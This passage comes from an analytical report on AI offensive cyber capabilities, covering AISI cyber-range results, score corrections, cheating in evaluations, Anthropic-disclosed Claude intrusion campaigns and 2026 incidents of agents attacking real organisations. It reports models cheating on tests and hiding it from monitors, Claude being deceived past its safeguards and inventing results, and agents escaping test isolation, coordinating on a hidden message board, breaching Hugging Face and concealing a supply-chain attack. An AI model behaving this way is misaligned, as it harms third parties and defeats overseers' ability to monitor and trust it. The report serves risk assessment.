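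More attempts would narrow the intervals. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the plausible success rates would run from 21% to 40%. At $85 each, a hundred runs with Opus 4.6 would cost about $8,500, and checking the records would also take staff time. But a hundred attempts at "The Last Ones" would give a precise success rate for that network only. They would be little help in predicting the rate on another network, which might have a different obstacle at step 10. AISI had only two ranges in May 2026, so it did not use them to estimate time horizons.

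How much the exact success rate matters depends on whether the attacker can try again. A model with a true success rate of 7% has about an even chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts, and one with a rate of 30% has a 97% chance. A failed attempt on the range only uses tokens, but at a real company it may alert the staff, who then change the passwords and close the way in.

### No defenders

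"The Last Ones" has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model doesn't need to avoid detection. UK AISI and CAISI also point out that, unlike a real network, the range contains an intentional attack path. Its designers made sure that 32 steps lead from the starting point to the database. In a real network, a flaw on one machine may not help an attacker get any further.

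In April 2026, AISI said it would build hardened ranges defended by active monitoring, software that detects suspicious behaviour on individual machines, and real-time response to attacks. It was still developing them in May, and in its July report on open-weight models it said that its ranges lacked such defences. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was trying out a new range alongside an existing one later that month. The report gives no scores and does not say whether the new range had defences. AISI's blog, whose latest entries are from late October 2026, lists no results from a defended range.

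The closest AISI has come to testing models against active defenders is an exercise on its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to search a staging copy of the platform for configuration mistakes. AISI says the search found several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The platform is a defended cloud environment, which makes it a harder target than the ranges. But AISI's own engineers ran the search in order to fix what they found, and finding a mistake is easier than carrying out an attack while defenders try to stop it.

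Other researchers have added defenders to ranges and found that attackers did much worse. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a paper from April 2026, pitted AI attackers against AI defenders on several simulated networks, the largest of which had about 30 machines. Depending on the network, the attackers' success ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. On a simulated military intelligence network of about 15 machines, an Opus 4.6 defender kept the attacker out of every machine for 48 minutes. It did less well on a business network, but the attacker still needed three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines.

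These results suggest that scores on undefended ranges greatly overstate what the same model would do against a competent defence, but they do not give a general figure for the gap. The defenders were AI agents, which few companies used for defence, and a human team might do better or worse. The defence's success depended most on the monitoring available to it. The attackers also spread to new machines only by using credentials, and an intruder who logs in with a valid password can be hard to tell from an employee.

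There is some evidence that models can get past simpler defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that leading systems could alter their attack code to evade protective software on individual machines. But in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of evasion tasks, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, though Astra reached the maximum on its other scores. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

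### Cheating

A model can also get a high score without doing what the test was meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the scope of the task or against the rules. Common examples, all unprompted, were searching the internet for the solution, attacking a machine other than the target, and probing the testing software for the answer.

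All five of the models in the study tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each did so:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found these cases with a second language model that read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning, and flagged suspicious actions. AISI adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified. The monitor probably still missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter more than ability.

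Simpler ways of detecting cheating did not work well. When AISI asked the models about their actions, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning was not enough either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

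Undetected cheating inflates a score. CAISI searched its old test records and found several cases of successful cheating. In some, CAISI says, models had found published walkthroughs of capture-the-flag tasks, and in others they had crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Someone who reads only the score would assume that a model that looked up the answer had found the flaw itself.

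Cheating cannot account for most of the rise on expert tasks, however. AISI reviews its records by hand before publishing results and, to the best of its knowledge, has not missed any cheating. Even if every one of GPT-5.5's attempts to cheat had succeeded unnoticed, a cheating rate of 11.4% would lower its score on expert tasks only from 71.4% to 60%. The rate on expert tasks may be higher than this average, since AISI has good reason to think that models are more likely to break the rules on nearly impossible tasks. But it would have to be several times higher to erase the rise, which started from zero. A single undetected cheat would affect range results more, turning 3 of 10 into 2 of 10.

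Cheating can also make a score misleadingly low. If testers count a run as a failure because the model cheated, they do not learn whether it could have solved the task legitimately. If the model cheated by breaking into the testing system, the score also leaves out a real hack, and that system may have been better protected than the intended target.

### Which requirements the tests cover

Of the seven requirements, these tests give the most evidence about pursuing a plan. Finishing "The Last Ones" takes 32 dependent steps, and the best models now do it more often than not. But the same work would take an expert 20 hours, or half a working week, and the takeover scenarios call for many weeks. The tests also cover part of the requirement to operate without people, since nobody helps the model during a run, but AISI chooses the target, provides the access and pays for the computing power.

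The narrow suite provides only indirect evidence of an AI's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. Its tasks require many of the same skills, but exploiting a planted weakness in a small exercise doesn't show that an AI could do the same with a zero-day in a widely used product.

AISI's published scores provide almost no evidence on the other four requirements. The model starts inside an undefended network, so its score does not show whether it could break into a well-defended one, stay hidden or survive eviction. "The Last Ones" contains no industrial equipment, and each run involves a single organisation, so a perfect score would not show that a model could produce a chosen physical effect or attack many operators at once.

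## Correcting for tests that understate or overstate ability

A model that completes an attack in a properly run test has the ability to do so, but one that fails may simply have run out of tokens, had a poor scaffold or refused the task. A measured score is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model could achieve in that test. The model could still do worse against a real company, because the test may have been much easier.

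### How much a token limit hides

AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit on its time-horizon tests partly because recent models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how much the limit understates ability. With 50 million tokens, the 80% horizon of the best models rises from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because it is longer than any task in the suite.

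A token limit understates ability most on long tasks, because they need the most tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. Every class of takeover scenario requires a plan lasting weeks, which would probably need billions of tokens, far more than AISI's tests allow.

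The most detailed measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 study led by AISI researchers. It covers seven tests in programming, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and hacking. Models made five attempts at each task, and in the hacking tests they were told when they had succeeded. The researchers plotted success against tokens used. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

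More tokens do not help with every task. Increasing the number from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Extra tokens seem to help with hacking because a model can try an idea, see whether it worked and try another. Newer models also need fewer tokens for the same work. The study's fitted trend implies that the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on hacking tasks of average difficulty that both could solve. But a low token limit still understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, because newer models keep making progress on hard tasks after older ones get stuck.

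A published curve makes it possible to estimate the shortfall. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, so the gain from the last doubling is a fair guess at the gain from the next. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so 100 million tokens would give about 35%. The same calculation gives 53% for a billion tokens, but that estimate deserves little trust because it assumes the trend holds far beyond the measurements.

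Cost would rarely stop an attacker from using a larger budget. In the joint study, AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success falls as the token budget grows, then rises once extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one to assume for an attacker who cares about money.

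### Scaffolds and repeated attempts

Some early hacking scores were far too low because the software around the model was poor. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives several examples. Meta reported a 5% success rate on one kind of memory-error exercise, and Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% with simple changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of exercises from a contest for high-school students, GPT-4o went from 40% to 92% after other researchers spent five weeks improving the agent.

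Petrov and Volkov wanted to know whether outsiders could get more out of the models than in-house testers. In March 2025 their organisation, Palisade Research, helped run a hacking contest open to AI agents, with $7,500 in prizes. Palisade used its own agent to gauge the difficulty, aiming for AI to solve about half of the 20 tasks. Four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four had a scaffold that its team spent about 500 hours on, while another's developer spent 17.

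A larger contest a week later showed that an unsuitable scaffold can make a model look much worse at hacking than it is. The 500-hour agent, called CAI, solved 20 of 62 tasks. Palisade's version of Claude Code, which had also solved 19 tasks in the first contest, solved five. About two thirds of the tasks required interacting with outside machines, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that.

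CAI's final rank, 859th of about 8,000 teams, was misleading too. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by CAI's makers, reports that it was 22nd when they stopped running it after three hours, while the human teams had days to continue. In a 48-hour contest on industrial systems later that year, CAI briefly led after seven hours and finished sixth.

Attackers can also improve an agent themselves. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave themselves eight hours of computing on a single high-end chip, at a cost of less than $36, and allowed no outside help. Their agent used a fairly small open-weight model and solved 58% of the InterCode test tasks at the first attempt. They tried five improvements:

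- repeating failed attempts
- letting each attempt run longer
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- retraining the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign its scaffold

Rewriting the instructions worked best, raising the baseline from 58% to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%. However, the improved agent could try a task repeatedly while the baseline counted only one attempt, so part of the gain came from having more chances.

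Someone studying a copy of a program can keep trying after a failure, but a live system may lock an account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues therefore counted only single attempts for targets that cannot be reset, and found that a small budget helped much less on those targets.

Since those two studies, the best use of a large budget has changed. Many older models got stuck early, so restarting was often better than continuing. AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. In the June 2026 study, splitting a fixed budget among ten attempts instead of spending it all on one added only 3 to 6 points on the programming and mathematics tests, and it lowered the scores of some of the newest models. The comparison did not include hacking tasks, but it suggests that one long attempt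 now achieves most of what repeated attempts used to add. Scaffolds also seem to matter less than they did in 2024, although large teams of helper agents, such as the 64 that testers gave GPT-6 Astra, may be an exception.

### Refusals, checkpoints and test restrictions

Testers can avoid refusals by using a version of the model without safeguards. This is the right version to test for takeover scenarios, because an AI that wanted to attack would not refuse to carry out its own plan. Scores for the public version are more useful for judging how much the model could help an ordinary criminal.

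Testing an early checkpoint can also understate a model's ability. This happened with Mythos Preview, whose later checkpoint completed AISI's industrial range in three of ten attempts. Developers may keep improving a model for months after the published test. A model could also underperform on purpose, and a low score would then be very weak evidence of what it can do.

Security measures at the testing organisation are a newer reason tests understate ability. AISI had given agents internet access in some tests because real attackers have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI tightened its controls after agents misused that access. The change was sensible, but later tests may deny models information that an attacker could look up.

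### Errors in the other direction

Tests often give a model help that a real attacker would lack, such as source code or suitable tools. Some even give it the vulnerability. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, which provides a vulnerability and measures whether the model can write a working exploit for it. A high score doesn't show whether the model could have found the vulnerability itself. If the vulnerability is public, the model may also remember it from its training data, so vulnerabilities disclosed after training ended make a better test.

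Undetected cheating also inflates scores. Testers sometimes inflate them by switching off protections that a real network would have, perhaps because those protections do not work in a simulation. But some help does not distort the results. For example, AISI tells models when they have succeeded in its hacking tests, which a real intruder can usually see anyway.

### Adjusting a score

Corrections for effort and corrections for realism answer different questions. More tokens raise a model's success rate on the test as AISI built it, while a security team would lower its success rate on a different, harder target. If a reader adds the two and lets them cancel out, the result describes neither situation. A better procedure has six steps:

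1. Write down exactly what the model did, including its checkpoint, scaffold, token budget, starting access and goal.
2. Work out a confidence interval for the success rate.
3. Remove successes that relied on cheating or remembered answers, and narrow the claim if a mistake in the test made part of the attack unnecessary.
4. If the score was still rising at the token limit, add the gain from the last doubling for each further doubling, and stop after one or two.
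5. Allow as many attempts as the real target would, which may be only one.
6. List the protections that the test lacked. If an experiment has measured the effect of adding one, use that as a guide, and otherwise limit the claim to targets that also lack it.

AISI's newest range result is a good case for applying these corrections. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range to date. Zero Energy simulates the Windows network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started with a network connection but no Windows account, and had to gain administrative control of the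 research section. They devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The five-hour figure in the headline, which also appears in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

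GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate. This interval accounts for luck, but not for flaws in the cyber range that could help the model on every attempt. AISI found one such flaw, a misconfigured router that let the model reach internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model could break in from outside, but much better evidence of what it could do once inside.

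Extra effort might help the model finish faster or beat a harder network, even though it cannot raise a 100% success rate. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". It also underestimated progress when it forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

The missing protections matter more here. AISI had switched off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation. The systems also lacked the latest patches, and protective software ran automatically but nobody was there to respond to an attack. Of these gaps, only the lack of defenders has a measured effect. In the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiments, attackers who faced defenders succeeded at most 55% of the time on any network. Those experiments used different models and networks, so the figure is only a rough guide to Zero Energy.

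Real networks may also be easier to attack than Zero Energy in some ways. The range has no real users to deceive and none of the old, forgotten equipment that many companies still run. Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at NCSC, thinks the range may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautions that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

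After these adjustments, the evidence suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards and once it can reach the internal services, can take over a small, hardened Windows network with no security team in at least about three-quarters of attempts, typically within a day and for a few hundred dollars. If the same network had all its protections switched on and a good security team on duty, the success rate on a first attempt could plausibly be from near zero to a little over half. This range is a judgement rather than a calculation. Repeating the test with those defences in place would narrow it far more than running another hundred attempts on the present version.

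## Weighing the AI-run intrusion campaigns reported in 2025

In two campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used Claude Code against real organisations. Nearly all the public evidence about them comes from Anthropic, which could see what the attackers asked Claude to do but little of what they did outside Claude.

### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

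The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, moved through networks and reworked its tools when security software caught them. It then sorted the stolen files, suggested ransoms based on the victims' finances and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic said that Claude made strategic as well as tactical decisions, such as which data to take. The instruction file and ransom notes in Anthropic's report are simulated versions, so outsiders can't use them to check this claim.

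Anthropic's description of the human role changed within three months. In August, Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the same operation. Both statements can be true if Claude carried out every stage while the criminal directed it, but the first on its own suggests that Claude acted much more independently.

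### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), released in November, describes a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it and banning accounts. It confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at up to four and reported that the US government was not among the victims.

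The group built a framework that split each attack into small tasks, gave them to several instances of Claude Code and tracked the results. Each task looked harmless on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests.

| Stage | What people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Built the framework, chose the targets, deceived Claude | Very little |
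| Reconnaissance | Set the general direction | Mapped several targets' systems at once and looked for weaknesses |
| Break-in | Read Claude's findings and approved the attack | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits |
| Lateral movement | Approved the use of stolen passwords and access to sensitive systems | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened |
| Theft | Approved the final choice of data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value |
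| Handover | Other teams apparently took over the access | Documented the whole operation |

The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of its own programming connected these tools to Claude. The framework kept records so Claude could resume an attack over several days without a person reconstructing what had happened.

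Claude sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude exaggerated its access and that this made human review necessary.

### What the 80 to 90% figure measures

Anthropic's full report says the AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work", which seems to mean the hands-on steps of an intrusion, such as scanning systems and testing passwords. Anthropic's shorter post under the same title applied the figure to the whole campaign, as did many news reports. The broader claim is misleading because the hardest part was building the framework, which people did, as Klein said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

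Anthropic estimated the AI's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not say whether it was counting steps, hours or something else. In one of the report's two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter times go together, and so do the longer ones, people contributed only about 3 to 5% of the working time. The AI may therefore have done more than 90% of these stages by time, but much less than 80% of the campaign by difficulty.

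The speed of the requests is good evidence that nobody was typing each one, but weak evidence about who made the decisions. Anthropic's count would also leave out any planning or hacking that the group did without Claude. Anthropic's post initially claimed thousands of requests per second, but a day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

People can control every important decision in an attack while an AI carries out nearly all the steps. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 steps, four of which are human decisions: choosing the target, approving the attack, approving the use of stolen passwords and choosing what to steal. The AI carries out 96% of the steps, but a person can stop the attack at any of the four decisions. In its post, Anthropic estimated that GTG-1002 had perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

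The campaign's relevance to takeover scenarios depends largely on how it would have gone without those decisions. If the approvals were a formality, an AI could have done without them. Claude's invented results suggest that at least some of the review was necessary, since an unsupervised agent that relied on a false password might waste hours or set off an alarm. But Anthropic did not say how often people overruled Claude, so it is hard to tell how much worse Claude would have done alone.

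The approvals probably took little time. If all 30 targets had needed four to six decisions of two to twenty minutes each, they would have taken 4 to 60 hours in total. Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. If Anthropic's account is right, the campaign is therefore strong evidence that AI can multiply how much a skilled operator can do, but much weaker evidence that it can replace the operator.

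### The criticism and Anthropic's replies

Outside researchers objected most to how little they could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as malicious domain names that other organisations can look for in their own networks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasted Anthropic's report with an October report from the security company Volexity, which had published indicators for another suspected Chinese group that used language models. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information for its article *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) and got no answer.

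Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with. That may have helped those organisations protect themselves, but it did not let anyone else verify the account. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know how often humans had intervened or what the attackers could have done with standard tools.

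Others doubted the claims themselves. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why attackers could get so much out of models that refused or misled everyone else. Part of the answer, by Anthropic's account, is that the group disguised its requests to avoid refusals and had people check for errors. Beaumont's objection that the attackers had invented nothing new is harder to dismiss, but Anthropic largely agreed and argued that combining ordinary tools was enough.

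Ars Technica also questioned the value of the automation when so few attacks succeeded. Without results from a human team attacking the same 30 targets, we can't tell whether Claude did badly. Anthropic's bans may also have stopped some attacks that would have succeeded later.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these reports, which advertise Claude's abilities and recommend AI for defence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta competed with Anthropic, so he was not neutral either. Claims that flatter Claude and that nobody can check probably deserve less weight. The admissions that attackers fooled Claude's safeguards and that Claude made up results deserve more trust, since Anthropic had little reason to invent them.

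### A checklist for disclosures

Five questions help in judging any report of an AI-run attack:

1. Who observed it? An AI company sees the requests to its model, and a victim sees its own network. Neither sees the whole attack.
2. What could outsiders verify? Published indicators help, and a victim's or another investigator's own account helps more.
3. How many targets did the attackers try, and how many did they breach? Reporters sometimes confuse the two. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that GTG-1002 had breached at least 30 organisations.
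4. What did people do? This includes building the tools and correcting mistakes as well as giving approvals.
5. How hard were the targets? A famous organisation may still have a neglected server.

Anthropic is the only public observer of GTG-1002, and outsiders could verify almost nothing. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated the main facts in a letter asking Anthropic to testify, but it took them from Anthropic's report, so the letter is not independent confirmation. The campaign breached at most four of 30 targets, or about 13%. People built the framework, chose the targets and approved the main stages. Anthropic calls some of the breached organisations high-value, which describes the information they held and not how well they protected it. The report therefore supports the claim that a skilled group using Claude could breach a few important organisations, but it does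 not show that any of them was a hardened target.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case with clearer numbers. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14 of them. The stolen data included donor records and about 140,000 records covering people's political opinions.

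Anthropic is again the main observer, but this time it published indicators, including network addresses and domains. These can help a victim recognise the attacker, but they don't show how much of the work the AI did. Outside evidence is somewhat better for another case in the report, a Russian espionage campaign, because in July Microsoft had published its own description of one of the methods.

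Anthropic places GTG-50029 among its most autonomous cases, with groups of agents working for hours or days under minimal supervision. But across all the cases, it found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets and reviewing results. At least four of the hacktivist's victims had websites with a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common website program, and Claude helped write the exploit. Anthropic says little about how well the victims defended themselves.

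The higher success rate does not show that AI attackers improved between the two campaigns. Political organisations and their websites are probably easier targets than large technology companies, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable.

### Scores against the seven requirements

| Requirement | Extortion campaign | GTG-1002 | GTG-50029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Entering well-defended networks | Not shown; it looked for vulnerable systems | Possible; defences unknown | Not shown; defences unknown |
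| 2. Unknown flaws in many products | Not shown | Not shown | One flaw in one product |
| 3. A plan lasting weeks | A month, with a person directing | Several days, with human approvals | A month, with a person directing |
| 4. Staying undetected, surviving eviction | Evaded some security software | Anthropic detected it | Tampered with backups to survive a clean-up; result unknown |
| 5. Controlled physical effects | No | No | No |
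| 6. Many operators at once | At least 17 potentially affected | About 30 tried, up to four breached | 42 tracked, at least 14 breached |
| 7. No human operators, own compute and money | No | No | No, but it used stolen computing |

None of the campaigns fully meets any requirement. They come closest to meeting the one for attacking many organisations at once, but stealing data from 14 organisations is much easier than controlling equipment at 14 power companies. In Anthropic's September report, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could change the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. This is the closest the report comes to a physical effect, and Anthropic does not report that they did so. An intrusion at a Mexican water utility is more relevant to the requirement for physical effects.

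The Russian espionage case offers better evidence on staying hidden. The group's AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it. This could help an intruder avoid automatic detection, but a security team may still notice the intruder's activity inside the network.

Future campaigns may also require less human work. GTG-50029 used publicly available attack software like PentAGI, an agentic offensive framework similar to ARTEX and Cairn. An attacker who downloads such a framework can skip much of the building that Klein considered the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation.

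The hacktivist also ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let customers' software use an AI company's models. An AI could perhaps use stolen keys too, but the models behind those keys run on the company's servers, where the company can watch them and cut off access. A hostile AI running a copy of itself on other hardware would escape the company's monitoring, so Anthropic's success in catching these campaigns is weak evidence of how easily anyone would catch such an AI.

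The newest models may also be capable of more than these campaigns showed. Anthropic found that the attackers in its September cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models.

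## Attacks that AI agents made without being told to

People chose the targets in the 2025 campaigns, but a takeover scenario has no human attacker. In 2026, AI agents attacked external systems without being told to, mostly while companies or government bodies were testing them. These attacks are the most direct evidence on the seventh requirement, that the AI operate without people, using its own computing power and money.

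### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts.

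The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them without the safeguards it uses in its products. It meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but about 1,200 found a message board that some of them had improvised on an internal service. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

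| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed some unauthorised access |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff traced an alert to the test but let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service they had taken over | OpenAI found the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
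| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | – |
| 10 July | Found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online | – |
| 11 July | Began running commands on Hugging Face's servers | – |
| 12 July | Spread further, although many agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC | – |
| 13 July | Copied source code, then lost access | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
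| 19 July | Gained wide access to OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach |

Agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one of these servers to having administrative access across several groups of servers. They also took passwords and keys, some private data and four private code repositories. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never became part of the product.

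OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The companies made the connection only when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios stressed that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

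### Why the agents attacked

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because nobody can exploit the specified flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the hidden strings that counted as proof of success. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were looking for the solutions themselves.

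According to METR, the attack was unnecessary because OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had. Hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist, and they were much worse at checking whether an attack was needed than at carrying it out.

METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope but joined in because they thought it would help their peers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

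The agents also organised themselves without human direction. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another with a larger budget, which then issued hundreds of assignments. Some agents persuaded others that were nearly out of budget to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably could not have.

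METR's account has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they found several mistakes in its work. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, though METR says it noted any cut that was important to its conclusions. METR's remit did not cover the extent of the damage, so the figures for what the agents reached come from OpenAI.

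### Other attacks on real organisations

AISI had a similar incident later in July. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent.

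The agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. It submitted the code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

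AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. According to OpenAI, the instructions specified which systems were in and out of scope but not what the agents could do with their internet access.

Two other cases are less well documented. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) mentions that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's tests, because a mistake had left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. It also reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Without details of the defences, neither case helps much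 in judging the agents' hacking ability.

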